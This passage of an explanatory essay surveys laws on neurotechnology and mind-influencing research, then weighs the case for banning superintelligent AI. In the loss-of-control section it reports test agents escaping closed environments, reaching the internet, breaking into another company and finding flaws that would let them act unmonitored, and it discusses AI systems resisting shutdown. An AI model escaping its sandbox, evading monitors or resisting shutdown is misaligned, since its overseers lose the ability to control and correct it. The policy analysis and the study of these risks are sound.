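Consent is a weaker justification for a treatment that changes the values a person would use to judge it. If a man takes a drug that makes him more trusting and is glad afterwards that he did, his approval may be an effect of the drug. If the drug instead turned him against the research, doctors would have to decide whether to follow his earlier consent or his current wish to stop. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with short, reversible treatments and asking him again after the effect has worn off.

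One person's consent can also put pressure on another. If most surgeons in a hospital took a drug that kept them alert through the night, a colleague who refused it might lose her job. The hospital could protect her by forbidding managers to ask about the drug, without stopping anyone from studying it.

Supporters of a ban are right that volunteers in a study cannot consent on behalf of people whom someone later manipulates using its results. A government would normally protect those people by punishing whoever manipulates them. It has a reason to stop the research instead only if it cannot catch or deter the manipulators and they could not get the same knowledge elsewhere.

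## Laws and guidelines on research that acts on the mind

Lawmakers have mostly restricted what people may do with methods of influencing minds and left scientists free to study them. None of the instruments in the table makes it a crime simply to investigate how to control a mind. China restricts research the most, because some projects there need permission from two separate groups of reviewers. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts laboratory work, but only when the work is meant to produce a weapon.

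| Instrument | Does it reach research? | Who decides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2025) | Yes, through ethical standards | Each member state | No |
| China's BCI guidelines (2024) | Yes | Ethics committees | No |
| China's ethics review measures (2023) | Yes; seven kinds need a second review | The institution's committee, then an expert panel | Yes |
| China's AI ethics measures (2026) | Yes; three kinds need a second review | A committee or service centre, then an expert panel | Yes, through penalties in other laws |
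| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applied since 2025) | Mostly not | National regulators and courts | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention decision (2021) | Only the development of weapons | The treaty's member states | The treaty is; the decision's force is open to dispute |
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Yes, in general terms | Congress and the courts | Yes |
| US state laws on neural data (since 2024) | Very little | State authorities | Yes |

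### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The Recommendation, which is also addressed to companies and research organisations, is described by UN News (2025) as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. The law firm Covington says on its blog, Inside Privacy, that regulators might cite the Recommendation when they enforce existing privacy laws.

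Its prohibitions are requests to governments, and most concern the use of neurotechnology. It asks states to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and to ban marketing that uses neurotechnology on people while they sleep. It also asks them to forbid any direct or indirect pressure to accept enhancement. That rule would help, for example, a surgeon who felt pressure to wear a headset because all their colleagues wore one to stay alert.

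A brochure from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions describes further protections. Governments should prevent anyone from using neurotechnology for social control, such as making people conform politically. Healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. Schools that use it need oversight, partly because pupils might become dependent on it or lose skills.

The Recommendation is less definite about enhancement in adults. It asks states to prohibit uses that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and then to decide for themselves which applications are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict conditions. One government could conclude that any implant that alters mood threatens identity while another allowed every implant that its user wanted, and both could claim to be following the text.

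The Recommendation mostly encourages research. It calls for scientists to meet rigorous ethical standards, but also for governments to support medical neurotechnology with grants and tax incentives. The adopted text calls for the technology to improve health "particularly in resource-limited settings".

UNESCO's constitution requires each member state to submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, in this case by November 2026. States face no penalty if they submit it but change nothing. The United States, where many brain-implant companies are based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

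### China's three layers

China's guidelines for BCI research are the mildest of its three layers of rules. Besides limiting enhancement devices that replace human decisions, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission wants strict control of research that could cause addiction or affect normal thought and behaviour. It still allows enhancement research on regulating attention, sleep or memory if the benefit is clear and the oversight is strict.

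The guidelines' chapter on enhancement describes only non-invasive devices and has no specific rule on putting enhancing implants into healthy volunteers. Such research would still need sufficient evidence of safety and benefit, which the commission requires for all invasive research. That requirement would be hard to meet for brain surgery on a healthy person.

The second layer is binding. Since 1 December 2023, Chinese institutions that do sensitive research in fields such as medicine and AI have had to set up ethics committees of at least seven members, including some from outside the institution. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, sets out the procedure. A project needs the votes of two-thirds of the committee members present. Projects of seven listed kinds then go to a panel of at least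 five outside experts, organised by a ministry or a provincial government, where two-thirds must again agree. No member of the first committee may join the panel.

Four of the seven kinds concern the mind or human decisions:

- clinical studies of invasive BCIs for neurological and mental illness
- human-computer "fusion" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or channel social awareness
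- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

The other three are biological and include basic research on altering the genes of human embryos. Building software that can sway public opinion therefore requires the same procedure as that research.

The panel checks that the first committee obeyed the law and assessed the risks reasonably. It may approve any of the seven kinds, so research on the list needs permission but is not banned outright. After approval, the committee generally reviews the project again at least every six months. A scientist who skips the review can face administrative penalties, and prosecution if the conduct is also a crime.

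It is less clear whom the rule on public opinion protects. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) summarises a draft of the later AI measures and describes their purpose as preventing technology from endangering lives or undermining the "Communist Party-led social order". Review on those terms could stop a company from manipulating citizens, but it could also stop citizens from organising. Officials also choose the panel, so a project that would help the government guide opinion might pass easily.

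The third layer is a set of measures that deals only with AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), ten government departments adopted the measures on 20 March 2026 and published them in early April. They took effect at once. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, including risks to human dignity. Their list of work that needs a second review repeats the last three of the four kinds above.

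Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains an unofficial English translation of the rules. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside "service centre", but the same centre cannot carry out both reviews of a project. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation. This addresses the fear of machines that nobody can overrule, but the committee must judge how much control is enough.

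Two features weaken the measures. A project may skip the second review if it already needs registration or official approval that includes ethical requirements, as many generative AI services do. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) describes this exemption as a way to reduce paperwork. It adds that the measures have no penalties of their own, so officials have to punish violations under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

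The final text also seems less demanding than the August 2025 draft, which required applicants to assess the risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology. In Geopolitechs' translation, the final version mentions only the risks of the technology's expected application. If both translations are accurate, a committee has less reason to ask how a manipulator could use the results, which is the main worry about dual-use research.

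Chinese regulators have since concentrated on the quality of devices. A standard issued in September 2026 sets requirements for the brain recordings used to train AI in medical BCIs and takes effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). The industry ministry has also formed a working group on BCI standards, with one team for safety governance, according to Global Times' *China sets up BCI standardization working group amid commercialization push* (2026). Neither step prohibits research on any subject.

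### Manipulative AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in *Article 5*, applies only when a system distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability" to make an informed decision, leads them to decide something they would not otherwise have decided, and causes or threatens significant harm. A chatbot that talked someone into signing a petition might meet the first two conditions, but it would seldom meet the third, even if half its claims were false.

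The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament pressed to include manipulative and deceptive techniques. The recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, mention brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. They also protect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy given with the patient's consent. The employer's overtime headset would probably be illegal if an AI system controlled it. If it only delivered a fixed current, the Act would not apply, and employees would have to rely on employment and criminal law.

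Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement highly fragmented. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion covers the prohibited practices too. A European intelligence agency that repeated MKUltra with AI would therefore be bound by human rights law and its own country's statutes, but not by the AI Act.

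Under Recital 25, an AI system not built solely for research remains subject to the Act even when a researcher uses it. The Zurich team used general-purpose AI models on a public forum, so a team that did the same in an EU country could not simply claim the exemption for science. Regulators would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

Europe and China apply their main controls at different stages. A European laboratory can develop a manipulative technique without asking permission under the AI Act, but nobody may sell or use it if it meets the conditions of the Act's ban. A Chinese laboratory may have to get permission first, and a committee can stop the project before any results circulate. The European approach is less restrictive for people who study manipulation in order to detect it, but it works less well against covert techniques because their victims may never complain.

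### Chemicals that act on the nervous system

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Before storming the building, Russian forces filled it with an aerosol that made people unconscious. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol's effects. British government scientists later found carfentanil and remifentanil, two powerful relatives of the painkiller fentanyl, in samples from survivors.

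The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, and it was unclear whether this covered sedating a crowd. Tear gas briefly irritates the eyes and throat, but chemicals that act on the central nervous system can stop a person breathing, and police cannot control how much each person inhales. On 1 December 2021 the treaty's member states decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the aerosolised use of such chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Russia was among those that voted against.

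The decision concerns use, but it also affects laboratories because the Convention forbids developing chemical weapons. Under the treaty's general-purpose criterion, a substance's legality depends on its intended purpose, so the same drug can be legal in a hospital and illegal in a police grenade. Anaesthetists may still study relatives of fentanyl, and toxicologists may look for an antidote, but a company that turned one of these drugs into an aerosol for riot police would, on the majority's reading, be developing a chemical weapon.

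The treaty binds its members, but the decision is an interpretation that some of them rejected. A state that voted against the decision could argue that a majority cannot settle the treaty's meaning for everyone. The decision also covers only aerosols, so an interrogator who injected a prisoner with a sedative would be judged mainly under the law on torture and ill-treatment.

The Convention might not cover a chemical that changed people's attitudes but left them awake. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. A gas that made a crowd delirious would count, but one that only made people more trusting might not, since they could still walk, speak and decide. The attempt to repeat the oxytocin result failed and nobody is known to have such a gas, so the uncertainty matters little for now.

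### Chile's protection of brain activity

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to explicitly protect the brain. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. This requirement covers research as well as use, but it doesn't prohibit any particular experiment. The amendment also requires Congress to regulate how such technology may be used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Senate approved a separate bill with detailed rules that same year, but it stalled in the lower house.

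The Supreme Court first applied the amendment on 9 August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, had bought a headset called Insight from the American company Emotiv. The headset records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and its terms let it keep data for scientific research even after a customer closed his account. The company argued that he had accepted the terms and that it had made the data anonymous.

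A lower court rejected Girardi's complaint, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him. It held that research on his brain data needed his specific consent, and that buying a headset and accepting its terms did not count as that consent. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The ruling therefore restricted research, but only when done without proper consent, and it concerned a machine that reads brain signals. No Chilean court has had to decide what the amendment means for a device that changes a person's thoughts, which is the harder case for anyone who wants to limit research on mind control.

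### Neural data in American states

Several American states protect neural data under consumer privacy law. In April 2024 Colorado became the first to add neural data to its privacy law, followed by California that September and by Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, but its definition covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's definition is wider, but its protection is weaker because consumers have to ask a company to limit how it uses the data.

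State laws also define neural data differently. California's definition includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which Connecticut's leaves out. California also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a customer's mood worked out from her eye movements would not count. UNESCO's Recommendation does cover eye tracking, heart rate and similar data when they can reveal mental states.

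These laws have little effect on scientific research, because Colorado and California exempt much of the data from studies that already follow the federal rules on human subjects. The laws also do not forbid anyone to alter a person's mind. They may still make manipulation harder, because a company that cannot freely collect brain recordings has less data for learning what influences its customers. They do not cover a chatbot that persuades through conversation, since it takes no measurements from the nervous system.

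### Whether new neurorights add anything

Much of this legislation grew out of a campaign for "neurorights", new human rights proposed in response to neurotechnology. One of its leaders, the Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, advised the Chilean legislators. His group proposes rights to mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from biased algorithms.

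Bublitz, who had himself proposed a right to mental self-determination, criticized this list in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022). He thinks that poorly defined new rights could weaken human rights in general, and that lawyers would do better to develop existing rights. International law already protects freedom of thought without exceptions, as well as privacy and bodily integrity. A right to free will is especially awkward because a judge applying it would have to choose between rival theories of what free will requires.

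The physician and ethicist Joseph Fins warned in a 2022 article on the unintended consequences of Chile's reform that rights designed mainly to keep others out of a person's brain could hinder research for people with severe brain injuries. Some of these patients are conscious but cannot speak or move, and a device that reads their brain signals may be their best chance of communicating. But they cannot easily give the consent that a strict rule would require.

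Defenders reply that the older rights are too general to guide anyone. Courts have rarely had to decide how freedom of thought applies to devices that act on the brain, so a company can hardly tell from that right what it may sell. Ienca and Andorno compare neurotechnology with genetics, where states agreed on special declarations about the human genome even though the law already protected privacy and dignity. On this view, some overlap between new and old rights is harmless because the new ones make explicit what the old ones imply.

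Girardi's case gives some support to each side. The Supreme Court also relied on existing Chilean law requiring informed consent to scientific research, so it could perhaps have reached the same result without the amendment. But that law was also available to the lower court, which still ruled for Emotiv. The amendment may have persuaded the higher court to take brain data more seriously, though one case is too few to be sure.

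The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because even a lecture or a cup of coffee changes brain activity, so a scientist cannot tell from Chile's constitution which experiments are lawful. Supporters answer that constitutions state principles and leave the details to statutes. That answer is fair if the legislature then passes the statute, but Chile's Congress has been slow to do so.

New rights would add most where existing law has a gap. If someone changes a person's values without touching her body, collecting her data or costing her money, she may struggle to name a law he has broken. A right to mental integrity could give her a claim. But a right defined in terms of neural signals, as Ienca and Andorno define it, would not help her if he used only words and images.

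## The case for and against stopping AI that would surpass human thinking

People who want to stop work on superhuman AI ask for stricter rules than the existing ones on influencing minds, because they think building such a system is itself dangerous. A computer scientist made an early version of this demand in 1976, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to build the most capable systems, were also asking for limits. The reasons for these demands differ, and a reason that supports one kind of limit may not support another.

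### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. He was disturbed by how much others read into it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he named research he thought scientists should give up. As Downes (2026) recounts, he believed that some proposals, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, should disgust every civilised person. He felt much the same about replacing people with computers in work that calls for respect, understanding and love. He also rejected projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, such as automatic speech recognition.

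In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach. He thought this intelligence would remain alien in some human matters, because computers and people learn from different experiences. A patient who told a program about her grief might get sensible replies, but Weizenbaum feared she would come to regard herself as a mere object. He compared such treatment to prefrontal lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders but harms the patient.

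In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) summarized why Weizenbaum thought it wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy: it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because language cannot describe all of human experience. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted the premise about whole persons. Elections rightly treat voters as anonymous, and someone claiming a state benefit may prefer a rule that ignores who she is to an official who understands her and dislikes her.

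John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", worried more about who would decide which research was acceptable. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) remarked that Weizenbaum's views, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant them literally. A month later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, he wrote that critics of technology were trying to gain power of approval over science. He argued that if people call a colleague's research obscene, others will start asking how to prevent it. He wanted a definition of obscenity that would tell "a poor AI graduate student" whether he was guilty of it. He also asked why a program should not treat psychiatric patients if it passed the usual medical tests, although he thought such work premature.

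Disgust turned out to be a poor guide. Researchers went on to connect computers to the brains of animals and later of patients, and some paralysed people can now type through an implant. Weizenbaum was more accurate in predicting that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on people. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how the US National Security Agency turned recorded speech into searchable text. But the same technology gives deaf people live captions, and few people would now wish it had never been invented. Buchanan pointed out in 1976 that almost any research interesting enough to apply has unforeseeable side effects.

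Weizenbaum wanted scientists to have the courage to refuse work that their conscience condemned. He never asked for a law, and he wrote that his judgments had no moral force except on himself. Buchanan replied that knowing a stranger has consulted his conscience does not necessarily make us safer. Weizenbaum had also asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. Buchanan answered that the public and its representatives cannot make an informed decision unless scientists give them reasons.

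Buchanan found a more useful idea in Weizenbaum's book, that a competent manager understands why a program recommends something and remains able and willing to overrule it. Buchanan therefore wanted programs that could explain their reasoning on request. That was feasible in 1976, when many programs followed rules that people had written. His standard is much harder to meet now with large language models, because nobody can yet read the reasons for an answer directly from the billions of numbers inside them.

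### Joy, Yampolskiy and the fear of extinction

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) could kill people. Weizenbaum had worried instead about how computers would change people's view of themselves. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large factories, but Joy thought that knowledge alone might let a small group misuse the newer technologies, and that their products might copy themselves out of control. He therefore wanted people to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and hoped that inspections and an oath for scientists would make relinquishment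 work.

Joy's contrast with the bomb fits engineered viruses better than it fits today's leading AI models. Training one of these models takes a huge data centre, which inspectors could find. But once a developer has trained a model, a thief could copy it easily, and then Joy's worry about small groups would apply.

Yampolskiy (2013) argued against AI research in *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* He pointed out that governments ban or restrict human cloning and some experiments on people because of the harm to the subjects, and restrict chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because of the harm to everyone. He thought research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was objectionable on both grounds. An AGI might be conscious, so experiments could make it suffer. It could also improve itself and outcompete people in every field, which would make humanity "unnecessary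 and so subject to extinction".

Yampolskiy gives too little support for the inference that humans would go extinct if they became unnecessary. Horses lost most of their work to engines in the last century, and their numbers fell steeply in many countries, but they survive because people are fond of them. Humanity's survival would similarly depend on the machines' goals, which some of Yampolskiy's examples address. A superintelligent machine told to make everyone happy might drug everyone, lobotomise everyone or have surgeons fix permanent smiles on their faces. This example is less convincing now that language models can interpret such a request well enough, but a system can interpret a request correctly and still do something else.

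Yampolskiy wanted to stop only some AI research. He proposed that boards of AI experts, like the review boards in medicine, decide whether a project was software for a limited task, such as sorting mail, or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to uncontrolled AGI could lose their funding or be partly or completely banned, with a possible exception for safety research. The boards would have struggled to tell the two kinds of project apart. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation, so a board could easily have classed it as a translation tool.

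### The Statement's two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is narrower than Yampolskiy's proposal because it does not cover AGI. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), several signatories say they want powerful AI tools for medicine and other specific problems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. He denies that it is a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense.

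Russell's description fits the demand for scientific consensus on safety. A drug company must prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, and this requirement is not considered a ban on medicine. But the company can start by testing the medicine on a few volunteers, while a developer can hardly test a superintelligence without building one. Russell's description also leaves out the demand for strong public support. Medicines don't need such support because people can usually decline to take them, but nobody could opt out of living in a world with a superintelligence. Some of the harms that the signatories fear, such as the loss of jobs and dignity, could occur even if the system stayed under control.

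The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans along with the Statement. In it, 64% thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figures do not support that, because the 95% may include people who have no opinion and people who reject unregulated development but still want their country to get there first. The institute was also campaigning on the question. Even an accurate poll of Americans could not show that people in other countries consent.

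The idea has since gained organised support. In March 2026 trade unions, teachers, actors and church groups backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. A declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both of the Statement's conditions. It adds that nobody should design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist being shut down.

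### Loss of control

The most serious reason for a ban is that people might be unable to stop a superintelligence. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and the model may learn to earn the rewards in ways they did not intend. Whatever its aims, being switched off would usually hinder them, and more money, computers or influence would usually help. People can deal with such a system as long as they can outwit it, but they could not count on outwitting a superintelligence, and they might get only one chance.

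Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of agents OpenAI used to attack its own defences found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their closed test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no trivial way for agents to do this while hiding from its monitors.

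*400 Scientists Demand International Oversight of Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called such incidents engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. He is right that the agents did not try to seize power, as far as anyone knows, and that engineers could repair the flaws. But people found these flaws while they still understood the software about as well as the agents did. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found another flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes when it reported them. A superhuman system might find such a flaw first and have no reason to report it.

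Nobody can say with confidence how likely the worst outcome is. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in June that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a crucial change as models pass human intelligence, so good behaviour in weaker models may not predict how stronger ones will behave. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, but this is a personal judgment, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to base an estimate on.

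### Obsolescence

Human obsolescence can mean that people are no longer the best at anything, or that nobody needs them. Being surpassed is easier to bear than it sounds. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet people still play, watch tournaments and pay for lessons.

Losing one's livelihood is worse, but it is a weak reason to ban superintelligence in particular, since AGI short of superintelligence could do most jobs. Governments could also deal with lost income more directly, for instance by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds.

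People have power because others need them, and money would not fully replace it. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse a dictator's order to shoot. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation. If AI took over that work, the pressure to serve people would fade, even if AI always followed instructions. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how widely AI replaces people and who owns it. Many systems at about human level could have this effect, so the Statement's ban might come too late to prevent it.

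### Dependence

Joy and Yampolskiy both quote a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, without people knowingly surrendering power or machines seizing it. Eventually, he argued, society would become too complex for anyone to run without the machines, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". His crimes have no bearing on whether the argument is true.

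People already depend on electricity and banking software that few of them understand, but some engineers understand these systems and can repair them. Kaczynski's scenario requires systems that no human could run or repair. The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is still limited, and it comes from tasks such as colonoscopy and school mathematics, which are much simpler than running an economy.

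Milder measures would also reduce dependence. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand, and a hospital could have its doctors work without AI one day a week. Such practice costs money, and a company that skips it may drive out one that doesn't, but a government could require the practice of everyone without restricting research. Dependence is a stronger reason for a ban when combined with loss of control, because an off switch is little protection if nobody dares to use it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 against a "handover" of society to AI and wanted the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable.

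### Artificial minds that might suffer

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wants to protect the machines themselves from suffering. He argues that a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, can be in states that feel bad to it, and experiences those states as real and its own. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a machine meets these conditions. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could create suffering in millions of copies before anyone noticed.

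This concern has little to do with whether an AI surpasses humans. A fairly simple system might suffer while a superintelligence felt nothing, so a ban on superintelligence could fail to prevent the harm. Metzinger's proposal fits the concern better, but a company that never asks whether its models are conscious does not "knowingly" risk anything, in the proposal's wording. The rule could therefore discourage the research needed to find out.

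A moratorium would also prevent the creation of artificial minds that might have been happy. Metzinger gives more weight to avoiding suffering, which seems reasonable for minds that do not exist yet, since they lose nothing if their creation is delayed. But the delay would harm biological people if superintelligence would have cured their diseases.

### When delay pays

A small calculation shows how to compare that loss with the danger. Suppose that a superintelligence would be hugely beneficial if it went well and would destroy everything of value if it went badly. Let *p* be the risk of disaster if developers launch it now, *p′* the risk if they wait, and *d* the share of the benefits that waiting would lose. On average, launching now yields a fraction 1 − *p* of the full benefits, and waiting yields (1 − *p′*)(1 − *d*). So delay pays if

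(1 − *p′*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *d* < (*p* − *p′*) / (1 − *p′*).

If waiting would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, it is worthwhile as long as it sacrifices less than about 8% of the benefits. The acceptable loss depends mostly on how much waiting reduces the risk.

| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
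| 50% | 10% | 44% |

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. If the only harm from waiting were that these people missed the benefits, a loss of 8% would correspond to a delay of about ten years.

The calculation assumes that both risks are known and that waiting reduces the danger. Waiting might instead increase it, for example by letting a less careful rival launch first. The calculation also gives no value to the years people live before the launch, and it ignores other dangers during the wait, such as an engineered plague that a superintelligence might have prevented. Finally, it treats the decision as a choice between two dates, although developers could wait, test the system and then decide again, or never launch it.

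The loss from delay also depends on whose interests count. If future generations matter as much as people alive today, a ten-year delay would lose a tiny share of what humanity might achieve over thousands of centuries, while extinction would lose all of it. In that case *d* is close to zero, and even a slight reduction in risk would justify a long wait.

### Bostrom's case for moving soon

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within decades. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for nothing.

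He first compares launching superintelligent AI now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would have about 1,400 years left. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

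The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. When he gives extra years less weight, the best launch date moves later. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, far below 97%, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

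In models where safety improves over time, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate-to-slow pace. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting gains little. These models use a constant death rate of one in forty a year, which gives the right average lifespan but is more than three times the present death rate. They therefore overstate the loss of life from the first few years of delay. At one in forty, the 8% loss in the earlier example would take between three and four years instead of ten.

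Bostrom's main practical suggestion is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. This is a serious argument against an early ban, but it depends on developers being able to hold the system securely while they study it. OpenAI's agents got out during testing and training, and Bostrom's pause would keep the AGI in those same stages.

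Other critics reject his moral starting point. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that society should not base its decisions only on the interests of existing people. The reply was that governments usually consider even fewer interests, since they care little about foreigners. Many governments do neglect foreigners, but that doesn't make it right. In an introductory note to the paper, Bostrom emphasised that he had set aside factors that would matter to an overall judgment.

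The operation also differs from a launch in who agrees to it. A heart patient consents to her own surgery, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk without getting consent from each of them. Old and sick people would have reason to want an earlier launch than healthy young people, as Bostrom points out, so no single date could be best for everyone. This is a reason to require public support, as the Statement does, whatever the right level of risk may be.

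### What a ban could cost

The lost benefits are real but hard to estimate. Many of the 170,000 people who die each day are very old or ill, and nobody knows how soon a superintelligence could save such people. The Statement's supporters think that specialised AI tools could deliver many of the cures without the danger. If they are right, waiting would do less harm, and Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer delay. Slower economic growth would also hurt poor people more than rich people, which average figures don't show.

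A ban might stop careful developers while their rivals continued. Bostrom warns that work could move underground, to less scrupulous companies or to less cooperative states, and that countries might sign an agreement and cheat. Better chips and methods could also accumulate during a ban, so that once it ended, AI might advance in a sudden leap that was more dangerous than steady progress. To prevent this, a ban would have to cover chips and methods too, or last until it was no longer needed.

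A government strong enough to prevent the development of superintelligent AI would also be dangerous. Inspectors would need access to data centres, chip factories and possibly researchers' computers, and Bostrom fears that such a system could push the world towards totalitarianism. If the ban exempted national security, the work might continue in military laboratories, where outsiders could see less of it. But allowing the race to build superintelligence to continue also concentrates power, because whoever first controlled one might be much harder to resist than any inspectorate.

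Some researchers doubt that superintelligence is near. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a ban would protect nobody for now, and its harm would depend on how much ordinary research it stopped by mistake. Forecasts vary too widely to settle this. Yampolskiy reported in 2013 that many experts expected human-level machines in 20 to 200 years, while Irving now expects superintelligence before the end of the decade. Waiting for agreement on the date may delay a ban until it is too late, but a ban imposed much too early may seem pointless, and Bostrom warns that people would then be less willing to stop when it mattered.

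### Pauses and appeals in 2026

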